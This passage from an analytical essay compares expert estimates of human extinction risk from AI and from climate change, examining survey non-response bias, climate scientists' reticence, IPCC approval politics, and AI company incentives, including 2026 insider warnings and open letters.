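About 54 percent of non-respondents would have to put the risk at 1 percent or less, compared with 30 percent of respondents. The 30 percent is an assumption, but it is probably close. The middle half of the answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, which would fit a range from 1 to 20 percent. In that case, at least a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less. The exact share has little effect on the result, which would be 52 percent instead of 54 if the share were 40 percent instead of 30.

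For the same bound, researchers who put the risk at 1 percent or less would have had a response rate of 9 percent, and everyone else a rate of 21 percent. A gap of that size is possible, because 9 percent is 60 percent of the average rate, almost exactly the shortfall that Grace's team found among people in industry. The bound alone therefore doesn't rule out a median of only 1 percent for the whole field, but opinions about extinction would have to affect people's willingness to respond about as strongly as working in industry did.

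AI Impacts gives several reasons why opinions probably had a much smaller effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes. Most people who ignored the invitation probably didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. Some may have recognised the team or followed links to its earlier surveys. But when Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations in 2022, the response rate didn't change systematically.

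About 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions answered none. That is roughly 490 people, or 3 percent of all non-respondents. Even if all of them left because they thought the risk was negligible, they would be far too few to bring the median down to 1 percent. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end.

Some people who never opened the survey could still have stayed away because of their opinions. The field's median would be 1 percent only if about a third of non-respondents declined because they put the risk at 1 percent or less, assuming the rest would have answered as the respondents did. In 2024, Grace's team asked non-respondents why they had declined, and only 12 explained. Two gave reasons connected to their opinions, such as a fear that the results would help campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are too few to establish the true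 share, but AI Impacts thinks that even 10 percent would be surprisingly high.

Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median of 5 percent, while those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9 percent. Strong feelings about extinction are unlikely to have drawn the less engaged group to the survey. If worried enthusiasts were overrepresented, correcting for that would move the result towards the less engaged group's median, which is still 5 percent.

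This evidence can't replace the missing answers of experts such as Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and reject the survey's approach. If many of them declined to take part, the 9 percent median for the more engaged group is probably too high. The published figures for this group also contain an error. One table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows 71 percent of the more engaged respondents giving an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10 percent chance, so their median must be above 10 percent, but another table gives it as 5 percent.

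Together, the defences make it unlikely that non-response bias accounts for most of the 5 percent median, although it may have raised the figure a little. They support the mean less well. If the non-respondents' mean were 8 percent, the whole field's mean would be about 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among respondents. An outsider who uses the mean to represent AI researchers' views should therefore be more cautious about non-response than one who uses the median.

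### Why the climate side cannot be corrected in the same way

A median of 1 percent for AI would still be ten times the illustrative climate estimate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier. The AI median would have to fall to 0.1 percent to match it. That might take less bias than one would expect, because many respondents gave very low answers. When Grace's team asked about the next 100 years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19.9 percentage points, which suggests that about a quarter of respondents answered 0.1 percent or less. In that case, the field's median would be about 0.1 percent if people with such views had been a third as likely to respond as everyone else. The evidence on non-response doesn't suggest a difference that large, so this bias alone probably doesn't reverse the ranking.

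Nobody can do this calculation for climate change, because no survey on extinction records who was invited and how many answered. There are only a handful of published statements, by people such as Schlosser and Kemp. If these were counted as responses in the formula above, the respondents' share would be close to zero, and the median would depend completely on people who haven't stated a view.

The direction of the bias is also unclear. Scientists who think extinction is a serious possibility have more reason to write about it, which would make the published statements more alarming than the field as a whole. But journalists and universities that want a balanced answer for the public may turn to scientists known for moderate views, which would make the statements more reassuring.

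The IPCC authors whom Wynes and colleagues surveyed about future warming are a suitable sample for a similar survey about extinction. Its organisers could estimate how much the non-respondents might alter the result, as Grace's team did for AI.

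## Incentives and professional norms in the two fields

Even a representative survey could mislead outsiders if the experts had reasons to overstate or understate the risk. Climate scientists might play down the worst outcomes for fear of ridicule, and AI researchers might gain from making their technology sound powerful. Either would weaken the argument's fourth premise, that no difference in bias between the fields is large enough to reverse the ranking. Pressures that lower the AI estimates or raise the climate ones would strengthen it, because the true gap between the two risks would then be wider than the gap between the experts' estimates.

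### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists have a professional habit of reticence, withholding or softening alarming judgements that the evidence might support. The paper calls this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists prize restraint and objectivity, so they tend to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

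The team's main evidence is a comparison of IPCC projections with later events. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. Temperature projections were mostly accurate, and the IPCC's first report, from 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

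Sometimes scientists give no number at all. While the IPCC was writing its 2007 report, new observations showed that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than in its models. The report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but this range left out any future acceleration of the ice flow. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the report's authors said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to give an estimate might count as "the ultimate version of under-prediction". If so, the lack of any figure from climate scientists for human extinction could be an example.

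Scientists risk public criticism when they warn of a danger that doesn't materialize. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures the IPCC published.

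Fear of attack is only part of the explanation. Some palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry or government had a stake in the answer. Because that dispute was about a sudden mass extinction, it may be a better guide than sea-level projections to how scientists react to the idea of human extinction.

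Later checks give the hypothesis mixed support. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by about 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming*, which compares three generations of climate models, found that average projections for land were 0.06 to 0.20°C too low.

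If climate scientists put the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000, it would take a fiftyfold error to make the two risks equal, and these errors are much smaller. But a small error in a central estimate can greatly change the probability of an extreme. Suppose scientists' forecasts of warming follow a bell curve centred on 3°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of more than 6°C is then 0.13 percent. If the curve should be centred on 3.5°C, the chance is 0.62 percent, nearly five times higher. Mild reticence about warming could therefore lead scientists to understate the chance of the worst cases by a larger factor, though extinction would require more than extreme warming.

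### Contrarian arguments in scientists' own language

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Seepage* (2015), describe a related pressure. They argue that people who deny or minimise climate change influence even the scientists who publicly rebut them. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Seepage*, a summary by Lewandowsky, gives three psychological mechanisms:

- **Stereotype threat.** Scientists who know that critics call them alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the description.
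- **Pluralistic ignorance.** When a minority view gets a lot of publicity, members of the majority may wrongly think that few colleagues agree with them, and keep quiet.
- **The third-person effect.** People usually think that persuasive messages affect others more than themselves, so scientists may not notice that repeated claims have influenced them.

Lewandowsky's team uses the "pause" in global warming as its example. The planet warmed more slowly for some years after 1998, and contrarians said that warming had stopped. Climate scientists disagreed, but many adopted the words "pause" and "hiatus" and wrote many papers to explain the slowdown. They had made no comparable effort to explain an equally long period of unusually fast warming up to 2007. The team attributes the difference to seepage.

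Some climate scientists recognised themselves in this account. In *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, Lewandowsky quotes Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, who suspected that attacks over his public statements had led him to "water down what I say". But Richard Betts, who led climate impacts research at the UK's Met Office, doubted that any climate scientist had seen the slowdown as a challenge to the basic theory of greenhouse warming. He also argued that the fast warming in the 1990s had needed no special explanation because it followed temporary cooling from a volcanic eruption.

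Lewandowsky replied that Betts was thinking of the wrong period, and quoted papers that presented the slowdown as a puzzle. But Lewandowsky accepted that the dispute was mainly about wording and scientists' motives, since all the papers had concluded that warming would continue. The case is good evidence that contrarians influenced scientists' vocabulary and perhaps their choice of topics, but weak evidence that they changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

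The survey of IPCC authors by Wynes and colleagues offers a rough test of pluralistic ignorance. If many climate scientists kept alarming views to themselves, respondents should overestimate their peers' optimism. On average they did, slightly, on two of the four questions. The median respondent expected net zero emissions in 2075 but guessed that peers would say 2070. On the two questions about warming, the median guesses about peers matched the respondents' own estimates. Wynes and colleagues say the results could be weak evidence that climate scientists avoid sharing alarming predictions.

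### Line-by-line approval by governments

Governments have to approve the summary for policymakers of each major IPCC report. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how delegates go through the text line by line, usually for a week, until nobody objects. The scientists on the podium can resist changes that contradict the underlying report, but they face strong pressure to compromise. Some censor themselves beforehand because they can guess which statements governments will oppose.

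Governments have weakened the language of IPCC reports in some well-known cases. In the 1995 assessment, delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to the statement that humans had an "appreciable" influence on the climate. According to the climatologist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, the delegates argued for two days before the word became "discernible". EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland later tried to have a summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't appear.

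Governments don't always succeed in removing passages they oppose. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions in 2013. The summary's authors had prepared for the objections, and the passage survived, although it was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measured how eight summaries changed during review and approval. All eight grew longer, by 17 to 53 percent. Of the 886 revisions classified in one summary, the summary's authors had made two thirds before the final session, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation.

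The cuts were concentrated in politically sensitive passages. A section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233, and three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income disappeared. The cut material was mostly about responsibility for emissions and what to do about them, rather than how severe the damage would be. A passage on global economic impacts more than doubled in length. One box on dangerous climate change grew by a third, and another disappeared. The passage on the "hiatus" also more than doubled, which fits Lewandowsky's complaint about the attention the hiatus received.

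One member of Mach's team, Chris Field, had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts, and Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes him calling the approval process "a little jewel". The team is therefore not neutral, but its members' opinion of the process has little effect on word counts.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line but don't negotiate the wording of the chapters, so line-by-line approval can't directly explain why the full reports don't discuss human extinction. Governments also approve each report's outline and could use that power to keep a subject out, but they haven't excluded extreme outcomes in general, since the next assessment has a planned chapter on low-likelihood, high-impact events.

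### The charge that climate scientists profit from alarm

Critics of climate science claim that its incentives favour exaggeration. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that scientists' work is biased because they compete for limited resources and want to tell a compelling story. The research Cato relied on found no sign that climate researchers leave out non-significant results, but it did find that abstracts report larger effects than the articles they summarise, especially in prominent journals.

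Reckova and Irsova found more direct evidence of exaggeration. They analysed 48 published estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and concluded that researchers preferentially report large values. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence fitted a range of 1.4 to 2.3°C. But the IPCC later settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, using several independent kinds of evidence. Either the bias was smaller than they thought, or their correction lowered the estimates too much.

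Critics also often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" to win public support. Brysse and colleagues print the whole passage, in which Schneider describes a conflict between being effective and being honest and hopes that scientists can be both. The passage shows that at least one prominent scientist felt tempted to exaggerate, though not that he did so.

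Very few climate scientists emphasise human extinction, though it would be an obvious subject for them if attention and funding strongly rewarded alarm. They may think extinction too implausible to claim, or the norm of restraint may be stronger than the rewards. Either way, exaggeration for attention or funding is a poor explanation of what they say about extinction.

Some scientists also have a strategic reason to avoid discussing extinction. Mann has argued, including in his 2021 book *The New Climate War*, that telling people they are doomed discourages them from acting. A scientist who agrees might say little about extinction even while thinking it possible. But Mann also thinks many predictions of doom are scientifically wrong, so a scientist who agrees with him may just be saying what they believe. Nobody seems to have measured how often concern about discouraging people changes what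 scientists say.

### The charge that extinction talk is marketing

In AI, the best-known charge is that companies use talk of extinction to advertise, because a product that might destroy humanity must be very powerful, and that attracts investors. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings partly as advertising, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has an additional motive, because it has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies, and that reputation becomes more valuable as AI seems more dangerous.

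AI companies have a financial motive to exaggerate how powerful their products are, but this doesn't show that warnings about AI are false or insincere. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) thinks scepticism about companies' boasts is healthy, especially before a share sale. He doubts, however, that a company would choose to advertise how damaging its product could be, since it could call its AI powerful without suggesting that customers might die. He also has the impression that many of the employees who warn about the risks are entirely sincere.

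A second charge is that companies want regulation that suits them. Strict rules can protect large companies if smaller rivals can't afford to comply, and frightened governments may let the companies help write the rules. Shendruk argues that fear of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, who profits from them and who gets to regulate the technology. Shendruk also calls it "a safe bet" that somebody benefits from the hype.

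The companies' lobbying only partly fits this charge. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted burdensome rules to keep out competitors would have less reason to fight them. But it might still prefer a national law it had helped write, so lobbying against state audit requirements doesn't rule out the charge.

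Companies and their staff also have financial reasons to play the risk down. If governments believed there was a serious chance of extinction, they could restrict AI, delay new products or hold companies liable for accidents. Employees who own shares would lose money, and some might lose their jobs. For an ordinary researcher, these motives are at least as strong as the marketing motive, because one researcher's warning is unlikely to raise the company's value but could damage their career.

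Conitzer uses a simple game to show why AI developers who fear extinction might still not stop, contrary to what people sometimes argue. Two companies decide whether to let AI systems design their own, ever more capable successors. Each gains 1 unit by going ahead, but if either does, both suffer an expected loss of 1.5. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a company that holds back when its rival goes ahead gets −1.5. Each would therefore rather go ahead if it expects the other to, although both would get 0 if neither did. Under these assumptions, a company's decision to keep building AI is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

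Competition seems to have affected some companies' conduct. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a former Anthropic researcher said the company was racing because it believed it was the only responsible one. That suggests another possible bias, since people who believe rival AI would be dangerous have a flattering reason to build their own.

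### The warnings of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself, and said the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that this was a "marketing stunt". He said many executives and senior researchers softened their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private.

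If Coxon is right, AI companies have their own form of reticence, and outsiders hear less alarm than insiders feel. Coxon, like Shanklin on the IPCC, reports what colleagues believed but did not publish. His account has more support from colleagues than Shanklin's, because several current employees publicly agreed with him. But the people who replied were probably not typical, since those who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to reply.

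The most specific reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Shendruk's criticism gives the date as 2030, which makes Hubinger's claim more extreme than it was. Other insiders were less specific. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near future, an outcome people might survive.

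It would be odd for the company to advertise itself by admitting that it can't yet control its future products. But Hubinger's job is to make AI safe, and his field gains money and influence when people take the danger seriously. This motive is separate from the company's and closer to the one critics attribute to climate scientists.

Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so when the company's share sale brought in billions. The challenge is fair because nobody can accept his offer, so he gives up nothing by making it. Coxon gave stronger evidence of sincerity by resigning, though sincerity does not show that a warning is correct.

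*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has far more signatures but makes a weaker claim. In this letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities will advance faster than people can understand or control them. The letter doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, so someone who put the risk at 0.5 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent.

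The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their support probably made signing safe for junior staff, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many people were willing to defy their employers. A coordinated slowdown could also help the leading companies by easing the pressure to spend and compete. An outsider therefore can't tell from the letter whether the signatories were motivated by sincere concern or self-interest.

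### Caution among academic AI researchers

Academic AI researchers have a norm of reticence similar to that of climate scientists. Earlier researchers promised too much, and when the results fell short, the field lost its reputation and went through periods known as "AI winters". Conitzer says this made researchers much more cautious, and they emphasised rigorous results over predictions. He recalls a 2017 conference where academics like himself avoided speculating about the future while a separate group of futurists talked freely about an "intelligence explosion". He finds academics still a little more cautious today, though AI systems can now do so much that there is less to speculate about.

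This norm would tend to lower estimates of both AI's future abilities and its dangers. Researchers have repeatedly moved their forecasts of advanced AI to earlier dates, as one would expect if caution had made them too conservative. But the pace of progress could have surprised them for other reasons, and a cautious forecast of AI's abilities doesn't necessarily mean a low estimate of extinction risk. Conitzer's recollections also come from one person, whereas Brysse's team drew on interviews and a record of projections.

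### Public statements and confidential answers

Commercial motives should affect answers to the 2023 AI survey much less than they affect public statements. Grace's team didn't publish answers under respondents' names, and a single answer among 1,321 could hardly raise a company's share price or provoke an employer. If marketing raised estimates from people in industry and academic caution lowered those from academics, the industry median should have been higher, but the two medians were equal. Both effects could still exist but be too small to show, because the answers cluster on round numbers.

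Hubinger's estimate is higher than the survey's median, even though it covers only deaths and only ten years. But about two fifths of the answers to the survey's 100-year question were 10 percent or more, so estimates of that size were already common nearly three years before the warnings of 2026, among people with little to gain from them. Laboratory staff have also seen systems that outsiders haven't, so part of the difference may be due to information rather than incentives.

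Confidentiality doesn't remove every bias. A researcher who has learned to distrust dramatic claims will probably distrust them in private too. Respondents also have little reason to think hard about answers they won't have to defend, whereas Hubinger will have to defend his. An outsider should prefer the survey for measuring what the field believes and signed statements for learning why.

Climate scientists have given no confidential answers about extinction to compare with their public ones. The median temperature estimate that IPCC authors gave Wynes and colleagues matches published projections for current policies, so they do not seem to expect much more warming than they say publicly. They could still be more worried in private about social collapse, on which they have published less.

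### The direction and strength of each pressure

| Field | Pressure | Who feels it | Effect on stated risk | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Norm of restraint | Scientists, especially in joint assessments | Lowers it | Moderate: some low projections and interviews, but a fairly accurate record overall |
| Climate | Fear of attack, and seepage | Scientists who speak publicly | Lowers it | Moderate for wording, weak for estimates |
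| Climate | Government approval | Authors of IPCC summaries | Softens statements about responsibility; unclear for severity | Strong that it changes the text, weak for extreme risks |
| Climate | Concern that doom discourages action | Scientists who speak publicly | Lowers it | Weak: a stated argument, with no measured effect |
| Climate | Funding and attention | Researchers and journals | Raises it | Weak to moderate: signs of selective reporting and emphasis |
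| AI | Marketing | Companies and executives | Raises it | Weak: a clear motive, but no demonstrated effect |
| AI | Hope of favourable regulation | Companies | Raises it | Weak: lobbying against audits partly contradicts it |
| AI | Fear of lost income or strict regulation | Companies and staff | Lowers it | Weak to moderate: Coxon's testimony and lobbying |
| AI | Memory of past overpromising | Academic researchers | Lowers it | Weak: mainly Conitzer's account |

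On balance, the IPCC's physical projections probably understate climate change slightly, most clearly for ice sheets. The same professional habits probably make climate scientists less willing to discuss extinction in public, but nobody has shown that their private estimates of the risk are higher, so the direction of any bias about extinction is a guess.

The direction of the net bias in AI risk estimates is unknown. Company staff have motives both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down, and no study has compared the strength of these motives. The confidential survey avoids most of them, and the medians for industry and academia are equal, which gives no reason to adjust the survey's 5 percent estimate for incentives. If incentives distort the comparison at all, it is more likely because climate experts understate the risk in their field, which would make the gap between the two risks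 look too wide. None of the evidence indicates that they understate it as much as fiftyfold.
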